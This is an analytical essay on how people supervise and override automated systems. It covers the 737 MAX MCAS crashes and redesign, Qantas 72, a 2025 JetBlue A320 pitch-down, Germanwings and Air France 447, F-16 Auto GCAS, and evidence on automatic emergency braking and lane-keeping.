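A person who supervises a machine has to be able to both notice its mistakes and stop it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show that a trained crew can fail to stop a machine even when the cockpit has an off switch.

### A command that kept coming back

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, such as near a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2020). Boeing corrected the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

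MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the elevator, a hinged surface on the back of the stabilizer that moves with the control column. They use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so it holds its pitch without constant pressure on the column. If the stabilizer is far enough out of trim, the elevator can't counteract it.

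With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. One command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, over about nine seconds. The original software took the angle from a single sensor, so a falsely high reading could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

The pilots could pull back on the column, but even pulling harder did not stop MCAS. On a 737, pulling against automatic nose-down trim normally trips a switch that stops the trim. MCAS bypassed that switch because it was designed to make the column heavier while a pilot was pulling. By contrast, pilots can override the 777's soft limits by pulling harder.

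The pilots could also use the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which overrode MCAS immediately. But releasing the switch reset the software, and if the sensor still read too high, a new nose-down command began five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer a further fixed amount, regardless of its position. Suppose MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 2 degrees before letting go. After one round the stabilizer is half a degree out, and after six rounds it is 3 degrees out, even though the pilot overrode MCAS every time.

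Finally, they could set the cutout switches on the centre console, which shut down the trim motor and disabled MCAS. After that, they had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three flights with the same fault

Before the first crash, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that an earlier repair had miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew followed the runaway stabilizer checklist, set the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. The defect entry after that flight was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency.

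On 29 October 2018, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Flight 610. It crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

Besides affecting MCAS, the false reading could set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and make the airspeed indications unreliable. The FAA concluded that the crews in both accidents faced an aircraft that was hard to control, several false indications and warnings, and an excessive workload. None of those warnings identified MCAS, which Boeing had not disclosed to pilots. The aircraft's software included a message, AOA DISAGREE, for when the two sensors gave different angles. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

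After the crash, the FAA examined the data from the previous flight and concluded that an average crew that didn't know about the problem could resolve it using existing procedures. One crew's success was weak evidence for this, since the next crew to face the fault had crashed. The agency still judged that the danger required urgent action, and on 7 November it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

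Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after takeoff, according to the Ethiopian transport minister's account in the state news agency ENA (2022). Ethiopia's preliminary report from 2019 records that this crew did set the cutout switches, but the first officer reported that trimming by hand wasn't working. Near the end of the flight, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs and, about five seconds later, another automatic nose-down command. All 157 people on board died.

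Air loads on the stabilizer increase with speed and make the hand wheel harder to turn. The FAA knew of concerns that these forces had played a part in the accidents, and had Boeing analyse and test them. The revised checklists state that slowing down makes manual trimming easier. The cutout switches could stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer further, but they also switched off the electric motor, which pilots who used the switches late might need to move the stabilizer back.

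### Whether the crews could have recovered

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and found Boeing to be the catalyst for what followed. The factors included pilot errors as well as the design, its certification and the airline's maintenance (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The investigators also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction (Euronews, 2019).

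The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reached a different conclusion about the accident it covers. As quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the report gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS, which it calls unrecoverable. It blames only Boeing.

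The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. It published its comments itself, which was unusual, because the Ethiopians had left them out (NTSB, 2022), and it later disputed several more findings (NTSB, 2023). French investigators joined the criticism in January 2023. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the disagreement as a rare split between authorities taking part in the same investigation.

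Calling the dive "unrecoverable" may be right for the last part of the Ethiopian flight but wrong for its first minutes. The earlier Lion Air flight is good evidence that a crew could survive the fault by using the cutout switches in time. It is not evidence that the Ethiopian crew could still have recovered near the end, when the aircraft was badly out of trim and the wheel was hard to turn.

Investigators can study the crew's performance without blaming the crew. In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that Boeing reconsider safety assessments that assumed pilots would act immediately and appropriately, and consider how all the cockpit's alerts would affect their response. A fuller account of what the Ethiopian pilots noticed, and when, might have strengthened the case against the design.

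### What the redesign changed

The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is stricter than requiring a better override, and it explains why most of the changes limit what MCAS can do before a pilot reacts.

| Check that had been missing | What Boeing changed |
|---|---|
| Comparing the two sensors | MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
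| Limiting repetition | MCAS activates once for each rise to a high angle of attack, and using the trim switches no longer resets it |
| Limiting total authority | MCAS stops while the pilots can still hold level flight with the column alone |
| Checking the trim command itself | A second flight control computer can cut off a wrong command after one second of disagreement |
| Warning the crew of a sensor fault | AOA DISAGREE works on every aircraft, and a light shows when MCAS has shut off |
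| Preparing the crew | Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and pilots must train in a simulator |

The sensor comparison deals most directly with the fault in the two accidents. Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees because sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage normally differ a little, and a tighter threshold would shut off MCAS when nothing was wrong. With only two sensors, the software can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree, so it uses neither. This avoids the problem on the A321 over Spain, where the system rejected the one working sensor because the two frozen ones agreed. But if both of the MAX's sensors froze at the same high angle, the comparison would not detect it.

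As an exception, MCAS continues to use one sensor alone if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA considers a further independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If MCAS did activate falsely, the limit on repetition would hold it to a single command of at most 2.5 degrees.

That limit on repetition may be as important as the comparison. Pilots can pause MCAS with the trim switches, and when they release them, it can apply only the rest of its original command. It also won't start unless the measured angle rises from low to high after the flaps are up, so a sensor stuck at a high value since takeoff would not activate it, even if the comparison failed.

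The cap on MCAS's total authority makes the column effective against it again. Boeing states that the pilot can now always override the maximum MCAS command with the column, although pulling back still doesn't switch MCAS off. Even a pilot who has never heard of MCAS should be able to keep the aircraft level by pulling back. The FAA doesn't expect the cap ever to be needed, given the other changes.

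While reviewing MCAS, the FAA and Boeing found a different computer failure that was very unlikely but could move the stabilizer, and the pilots would have had to respond in time. The check by a second computer guards against that failure and is unrelated to the accidents.

### Alerts, checklists and a circuit breaker out of reach

The old checklist had a weakness because MCAS moved the stabilizer, stopped and started again, which does not look much like a runaway motor. The revised checklist applies when the stabilizer moves continuously or in a way that doesn't suit the flight conditions. It also requires pilots to memorize the steps of controlling pitch with the column and speed with the thrust levers.

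In 2019 an FAA board evaluated an early version of the new software and decided that pilots needed ground training but no extra flight training. After further software changes, the FAA and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union evaluated the final version and required simulator sessions. Pilots now practise handling an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that they have to trim by hand, and a false high angle of attack on takeoff. They also practise each way of turning the trim wheel, including with both pilots pulling.

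Some foreign regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tested this in 42 simulated cases and rejected it, accepting that the shaker might go on vibrating. The pilots eventually found and pulled the right breaker, but they could not do so with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and doing it left them paying too little attention to flying. One had to leave the seat. The FAA also found that pulling one of the neighbouring breakers would silence the shaker but create new hazards that were hard to notice.

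This was a sensible decision, but the remaining noise still matters. The stick shaker was one of the distractions in the original failure, and crews still have to cope with it after the redesign. The FAA argues that they can, now that the aircraft remains controllable.

### Qantas Flight 72

Using more sensors than the one Boeing relied on is not always enough. In 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with three air data units, pitched down because one of them gave false readings.

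The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when the unit began sending intermittent spikes of false data. The other two units worked normally. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. The first pitch-down came two minutes after the spikes began, and a second followed (ATSB, 2009).

The computers' filter for bad angle-of-attack data was generally very effective. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators as saying that it could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The software mishandled the spikes even though the other two units were supplying good data.

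The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. Even a pilot who pulled back at once could do little to prevent injuries that happened that fast. The crew had enough authority to regain control and land the aircraft, but only a better filter could have protected the passengers from the first jolt.

The false commands on Flight 72 were also short, and the crew could recover between them. In the MAX accidents, MCAS left the stabilizer in a new position each time, so even an interrupted command made the next one more dangerous.

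### The JetBlue A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an independent copy of the US investigators' record, reports an altitude loss of about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

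BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* describes an uncontrolled pitch-down of about four or five seconds, which the autopilot corrected. It probably happened while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue identified the second computer as faulty and replaced it, according to the airline's report to the FAA, as cited in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

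Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. Airbus sent airlines an alert on 28 November, and European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that Europe's order covered the A319, A320 and A321 and required airlines to install computers without the fault. By 1 December, most of the affected aircraft had a safe version of the software, either new or older, and fewer than 100 were still grounded, according to SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity.

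NTSB Reports lists the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computers. Passengers who are suing JetBlue and Airbus point out that the French notice mentions a switchover between computers and not radiation. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they also allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers. The two explanations may be compatible, since corrupted data might have triggered the switchover.

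The event hardly tested the pilots' ability to override the computer, because the autopilot corrected the pitch-down within seconds. Airbus and the regulators intervened across the whole fleet, which no crew could have done. But they acted four weeks later, and only because the event had injured people without destroying the aircraft.

### Which overrides were usable

To override an automated function, a person must know about it, notice it acting, have enough time to respond and take an action strong enough to overcome it. The three cases differ on each of these conditions.

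| Condition | 737 MAX before the redesign | Qantas 72 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Missing on Lion Air 610; after it, crews had a revised procedure | Crews knew of the protections but not of the flaw in the filter | No one had identified the software concern |
| Noticing | The movement was noticeable, but the alerts obscured its cause | The pitch-down was obvious, but most warnings were spurious | The pitch-down was obvious |
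| Time | Enough for one crew of three | Enough to save the aircraft, not to prevent injuries | Too little to prevent injuries |
| Strength | Trim switches worked only briefly; cutout switches left a wheel that could be too heavy | The crew regained level flight | The autopilot corrected it |

The conditions also depend on each other. A pilot who doesn't know what is moving the stabilizer takes longer to find the right switch, and by then the switch may no longer be enough. A designer who checks each condition separately could wrongly conclude that the old MAX had an adequate override, because the switches were within reach and did disable MCAS.

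### Evidence that people can intervene in time

A person intervenes in time if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm can't be undone.

All four times vary, so comparing averages can be misleading. Suppose a fault leaves crews 20 seconds. If four crews in five take 10 seconds and the fifth takes 35, the average is 15 seconds, but one crew in five is too late. The slow crews are likely to be those with the most alarms to sort out, so a test that presents the fault by itself would probably miss them.

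The FAA and Boeing came closer to a realistic test during the redesign. They put four airline crews in a simulator without telling them what to do, and gave each crew at least four of seven scenarios, such as a sensor that reads 40 degrees wrong or breaks off on takeoff. Boeing chose scenarios that were hard to detect and manage. Such tests are good for finding confusing alerts, but four crews are too few to show that crews rarely fail to respond correctly. Four scenarios per crew makes 16 runs. Even if the runs were independent and all went perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that at least 99% of crews respond in time would take about 300 runs without a failure.

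A person's response time matters much more in a system whose safety case still assumes a fast response than in the redesigned MCAS, where the aircraft no longer depends on one. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for validating such assumptions. The FAA replied that it would consider this in its plans for research and possible rule changes.

Simulator crews also expect something to go wrong. Data from ordinary flights would show how pilots respond when they aren't expecting a problem, provided that airlines and regulators also examine flights that ended safely. Flight data from the day before the Lion Air crash contained a false MCAS activation, the crew's response and how long it took, but the FAA and Boeing examined the data only after the crash.

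## Can a machine tell when a person is wrong?

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot was alone in the cockpit and had set the autopilot to descend. No system on the aircraft had failed, and the autopilot kept it descending until the impact.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

According to BEA's *Final Report* (2016), the captain left the cockpit during the cruise at 38,000 feet. About half a minute later, the co-pilot changed the selected altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value an A320 accepts. The autopilot switched to an ordinary descent mode, in which the engines idle and the aircraft uses pitch to hold its target speed. The co-pilot later raised that speed to 350 knots, the highest he could select. The aircraft crashed just over ten minutes after he had selected 100 feet, and a terrain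 warning sounded 25 seconds before the impact.

Flight envelope protection did not prevent this, because an aircraft can fly into a mountain without exceeding its limits on speed, pitch, bank or angle of attack.

The captain could not get back into the cockpit. Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, assuming that the threat would come from the cabin. On this A320, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code, and the door would unlock after 15 seconds if nobody in the cockpit reacted. This let the cabin crew reach pilots who had passed out. But anyone inside could move a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so as often as they liked, so the code could not overcome a pilot who wanted to keep the door shut.

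BEA considered ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit, such as a fingerprint reader, a key that the pilot takes when leaving, or a lavatory inside the secure area. It recommended none of them because each would weaken security or add cost with little security benefit, and because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater risk.

European regulators quickly recommended that at least two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. A second person may deter a suicidal pilot and can open the door, but may not be able to stop the pilot. When a Japan Airlines captain pushed the nose down just before landing in 1982, the co-pilot pulled back but could not raise it, because the captain was pushing with both hands. On an EgyptAir 767 in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit and tried to pull up while the relief co-pilot kept commanding nose down. Investigators could not determine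 the relief co-pilot's reasons.

### What an automatic block would have had to recognise

A machine could have compared the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain, without needing to detect that the co-pilot was suicidal. The difficulty is deciding when the comparison justifies taking control.

The earliest opportunity to detect the danger came when the co-pilot selected an altitude of 100 feet. He had done the same on the flight to Barcelona that morning, also while alone, first for three seconds and later for most of nearly two minutes. Air traffic control had cleared the aircraft to descend at the time, and he set a higher altitude before any harm resulted, so the selected altitude was poor evidence of danger. A computer could still reject any altitude below the surrounding mountains unless the aircraft was approaching an airport. That would be a simple way to catch slips, but a determined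 pilot could disconnect the autopilot and descend by hand.

The evidence grew during the descent. The control centre in Marseille called the aircraft eleven times without an answer. The aircraft was also transmitting its selected altitude of 100 feet to French radars, but controllers' screens did not yet show it. Seeing that figure would have alerted them to the danger some ten minutes before the impact, though they could not fly the aircraft. But a crew that descends without answering the radio may be dealing with smoke or a loss of cabin pressure, in which case blocking the descent could kill everyone.

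By the time the terrain warning sounded, there was almost no innocent explanation for the flight path. An automatic pull-up at that point would have interfered with very few legitimate flights, but there would still have been three objections to it.

If pilots can switch off a system that overrides them, a pilot who intends to crash can do so too, but if nobody can switch it off, the crew has no remedy when it acts on false data. When stall protection wrongly activated on an A321 near Bilbao, the crew regained control by switching off an air data unit.

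Avoiding one mountain would also have left the same man alone at the controls. To save the passengers, the machine would have had to keep control, ignore him and land, or recognise that the captain was back and return control to the captain. Either is a much larger transfer of authority than a pull-up lasting a few seconds.

Finally, deliberate crashes are so rare that wrong takeovers could outnumber prevented crashes, as with automatic braking. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flight in 50 million ends in a deliberate crash and that the system wrongly takes over on one in 5 million. The system would then do more harm than good if more than one in ten wrong takeovers ended in a comparable disaster.

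BEA concentrated on keeping unfit pilots from boarding. Its eleven recommendations all concern matters such as psychiatric follow-up, medical confidentiality and the income of pilots who lose their licence. It also criticised the usual way of calculating acceptable medical risk, which is based on a second pilot being able to take over. A second pilot can replace a colleague who faints, but may not be able to stop one who is trying to crash. BEA therefore suggested that the accepted risk of missing a disorder that could lead a pilot to crash deliberately should be at least 100 times lower.

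### Air France Flight 447

A machine that could detect a pilot's mistake may already have switched itself off when the pilot makes it. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

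According to BEA, the flight control computers normally use the middle one of three measured speeds. If one differs too much from the other two, they discard it and average the rest. If those two then disagree, the computers discard them as well and change to the second version of alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection. A sudden drop of more than 30 knots in the speed they are using has the same effect.

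The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again before the aircraft reached its highest point. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

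Normal law's angle-of-attack protection was designed for exactly this mistake, but the crew made the mistake after the protection had gone.

The pilots still had a stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false warnings. When the co-pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

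Dropping the protection was reasonable because the computers had no reliable speed, but there are options between full protection and none. The A330 was in steady cruise with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and according to the BEA, this kind of icing generally clears within a minute or two. When the automatic thrust control disconnected, the engines stayed at their last setting until the crew changed it. An automatic mode that also held the last steady pitch might have given the crew time to work out what had happened, though turbulence would have made this harder.

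The crew also made errors. They did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and they never recognised the stall. The other co-pilot did notice the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, but this check was not enough.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a better example of a machine that can recognise a pilot's failure. It protects fighter pilots who are about to hit the ground by accident. In a hard turn, the g-load can drain blood from a pilot's brain until they lose consciousness. Other pilots become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *F-16 Fighting Falcon* cites US Air Force statistics in which flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses.

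The system works in a few steps:

1. It establishes the aircraft's position, partly from GPS.
2. It compares the predicted flight path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If a collision is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US fighter units, requires that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. This delay makes the system acceptable to pilots who fly low on purpose. Suppose a jet is diving at 600 feet per second and needs 2,000 feet to pull out. At 5,000 feet, the pilot still has five seconds to start pulling out, so a system that acted then would interrupt many intentional dives. If it waits another four seconds, it will rarely interrupt anyone, because a pilot who is awake and oriented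 would normally be pulling up already.

The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin material quoted by Defence Blog, so it is a soft protection. The override barely reduces safety for an unconscious pilot, who can't use it. On the Germanwings flight, an override would have let the co-pilot, who crashed the plane deliberately, disable the protection.

Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada training range. The system started to pull up at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports a similar rescue of a foreign student pilot who was training in Arizona.

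### How many pilots it has saved

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This figure, from AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is undated, but both counts are one higher than in an earlier AFRL total that ran to July 2020. A news report, EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, gives a higher figure of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), from the Air Force's training command, says the system is still being expanded and upgraded but gives no new total.

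These cases are better evidence than Airbus's figure for envelope protection, which compares whole generations of airliners. The Air Force can examine each flight to see whether the aircraft was heading for the ground and what the pilot was doing. But a few of the pilots might have recovered without the system. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 that lacked it and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a colleague's radio calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

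AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying into the ground. If that is right, and such accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, fitting the system to every F-16 could prevent about 73% of the total. But the 98% is a developer's estimate, and the count of saves doesn't show how many equipped aircraft have crashed anyway.

Auto GCAS depends on its position data and terrain map, and it doesn't prevent collisions between aircraft, for which the Air Force has developed a separate system. A former Taiwanese F-16 instructor told NOWnews that it also can't act if the mission computer supplying its data fails. He was warning people not to blame a fatal crash in January 2026 on the lack of Auto GCAS. According to *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026), the pilot in that crash had reported a software anomaly but also seemed disoriented.

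It is also hard to fit to older jets, because it needs digital flight controls. Taiwan had 139 upgraded F-16s without it at the time of the crash, and a Taiwanese general said the US Air Force had not equipped all of its own F-16s either. After the crash, Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up the work. The United States released new flight control software for joint testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

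Pilots might also take more risks because they expect the system to save them. AFRL has published the programme's warning that pilots must fly as if the system weren't there.

### Emergency braking on the road

Inagaki and Sheridan's model does not show how much harm wrong braking does in practice. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, provided some evidence in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*. She compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared cars that had the optional equipment with the same models without it. For automatic braking that works only at low speed, she compared two Volvo models with similar cars from other makers.

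| Equipment | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Hitting it, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed automatic braking | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning and automatic braking | −50% | −56% | +20% |

The first two columns strongly support automatic braking. A warning prevents about a quarter of these crashes, and a warning combined with braking prevents about half. The last column is less favorable. Suppose a group of cars with neither system would hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. The total would fall from 200 to 160 with a warning alone, but only to 170 with a warning and automatic braking.

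This result shows that an evaluation which counts only the crashes ahead leaves out some of the harm. It doesn't show that a warning alone is safer, because the study estimated each effect separately, for different sets of cars, and automatic braking did much better at preventing crashes in which someone was hurt. The 20% isn't a measure of wrong braking either, since a car that brakes correctly for a stopped lorry can also be hit by someone following too closely. This should happen less often as more of the cars behind get automatic braking.

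A much larger 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, matched police crash reports with the equipment on individual vehicles. Automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Both studies are observational, so differences between the drivers or the cars could account for part of the effect. But their results broadly agree, so the effect is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

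The evidence on false braking is much weaker. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in the way. Six complaints alleged a collision. In April 2024 NHTSA extended the investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles. Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software update could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking.

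The original Honda complaints amount to about one for every 6,000 cars. This isn't a reliable rate of false braking, because most drivers who experience it probably never write to a regulator, and some who do may have missed a real hazard that the car detected. The complaints are useful for finding a fault in a particular model, but they can't establish how often cars brake wrongly for each crash they prevent.

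### Why the ground is the easier case

An F-16 and a car both have to predict a collision a few seconds ahead, but the F-16 is predicting a collision with the ground, which doesn't move. The aircraft needs accurate data on its own position and on the terrain, and engineers can check the terrain map beforehand. A car has to identify an object it has never encountered and predict what that object will do. For example, the vehicle ahead may be turning off the road and about to clear the lane.

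Normal driving is also harder to distinguish from an imminent crash than normal flying is. Drivers approach stopped vehicles every day and brake late or steer around them. Fighter pilots may fly close to the ground, but almost never below the lowest height from which they can still pull up. In Inagaki's terms, the situation rules out flying on from that height without pulling up, while closing in on another car is often allowable.

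If Auto GCAS pulls up by mistake, the jet usually climbs into empty air and the pilot resumes the manoeuvre, although the jet could hit another aircraft or be exposed to an enemy. A car that brakes by mistake often has another car close behind that could hit it.

Auto GCAS also seldom has to oppose the pilot, because most of the pilots it saves are unconscious, or disoriented but keen to survive. Emergency braking doesn't oppose a driver who is looking at a phone, but it does oppose one who has seen the obstacle and is about to steer past it. Carmakers therefore often let firm steering or acceleration cancel the braking, but this also lets a confused driver cancel it.

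The danger in the Germanwings descent was easy to detect, because the mountain was as recognisable as any that an F-16 automatically avoids. But the case raises the hardest question about authority, because the pilot was awake and determined to crash, and a brief intervention would have returned control to him.

### Counting false and missed interventions

The F-16's flight tests illustrate that missed interventions are much easier to test for than false ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the final programme at Edwards Air Force Base included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. A test pilot can point the aircraft at the ground again and again to find out whether it pulls up. But false pull-ups in normal flying appear only over many hours of flight. Even if there had been none in 141 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one every 47 hours, at the 95%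 confidence level.

For both aircraft and cars, the missing data are:

- every activation, with the hours or kilometres travelled, and not just the activations that ended in a save or a complaint;
- recordings that let independent reviewers judge whether the danger was real;
- every crash of an equipped vehicle in which the system should have acted but didn't;
- the harm that activations caused, including to vehicles behind;
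- how often people overrode the system, and whether they were right to.

Carmakers could collect much of this evidence quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes wrongly less than once in a million kilometres, they would need about 3 million kilometres without any wrong braking. A thousand cars that each travel 15,000 kilometres a year would cover that distance in about ten weeks.

The hardest thing to find out is what the person would have done without help. Manufacturers could estimate this by running the software, without letting it brake, in cars that only warn the driver, and recording each moment it would have braked. If the driver then avoids the obstacle comfortably, braking would have been unnecessary. If the car crashes, the recording shows whether braking at that moment could have prevented it. The same method would work on flight data from F-16s that don't yet have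 Auto GCAS.

Silent trials would not show how cars behind respond to sudden braking, or whether drivers become less careful once they know the car will brake for them. To measure those effects, a manufacturer could turn on automatic braking in a random half of otherwise identical cars and compare all crashes in the two groups, including those in which the car is hit from behind. Such a trial would be hard to justify now that automatic braking appears to prevent about half of the crashes it targets. But a carmaker that doesn't know whether it is safer to brake earlier or to wait for more evidence could still randomly assign cars to software that does one or the other.

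## Does a person who has handed over a function still check it?

Lane centring needs a driver who will notice when it goes wrong, but leaves them little to do for most of the journey. Experimenters have tested whether people keep checking under these conditions, and several companies have unintentionally tested it on public roads.

### Taking the steering back on a test track

Hoc and colleagues had drivers control the speed of a car on a test track while a device steered it along the centre of the lane. When the drivers had to get around an obstacle, which the device could not do, they had trouble taking back the steering. Hoc and colleagues suspected complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it usually gets things right.

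Drivers could easily turn the wheel against the motor, so its strength was not the problem. But some of their remarks suggested that they did not clearly understand how the device worked or what they still had to do.

The device also took bends differently from the drivers, which probably made it harder for them to check it. If the device takes every bend in an unfamiliar way, the driver learns to ignore such differences, possibly including the one that means the car is about to leave the road.

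In a second experiment, the drivers steered and the device responded when the car strayed more than 60 centimetres from the lane centre. The experimenters made the car stray by briefly blocking the driver's view. One version of the device warned the driver with a noise and a shaking wheel, and the other pulsed the wheel towards the lane centre. The warning helped drivers recover, but the results for the steering prompt were inconclusive. Both kinds of help had more effect when the car was drifting into another lane than when it was drifting off the road, where the drivers' own alarm seemed to be the main reason they recovered. Hoc and colleagues noted no harmful effects on how the drivers worked with the device.

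The two experiments mostly tested different things, so they do not establish that people stay alert when a machine checks them and stop paying attention when they check the machine. The steering device could not handle the obstacle, whereas the drifts were exactly what the warning device could detect. Mas and colleagues report that mutual control had no clear effect on avoiding an obstacle in their experiment, and that safety rules and technical limits restricted what anyone could test on the track.

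Hoc and colleagues also thought that drivers would need longer experience with the steering device to trust it properly and work well with it. But more experience could lead a driver to trust the device too much and decide, after months of good steering, that watching it is unnecessary.

### First reactions to a parked truck

Mas and colleagues studied the problem in a simulator. Their drivers covered about 14 kilometres of country road, first without help and then in groups of nine with the lane departure warning, the lane keeping assistant or neither. As a distraction, the drivers repeatedly had to find the one larger circle among 66 on a side screen.

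All 27 drivers avoided the parked truck, and the groups did not differ significantly in how far they first turned the wheel or how long that first movement took. However, drivers in the two assisted groups turned further when the truck was more directly in their way at the start. In the unassisted group this relation was weak, and the size of the turn was more closely related to the truck's position relative to the car afterward. Mas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the assisted drivers reacted more and anticipated less, and suspect that driving with the devices had changed their habits.

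The evidence for that inference is weak because each group had only nine drivers. The correlation between the truck's initial position and the size of the turn was 0.87 with the lane keeping assistant and 0.43 without help. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

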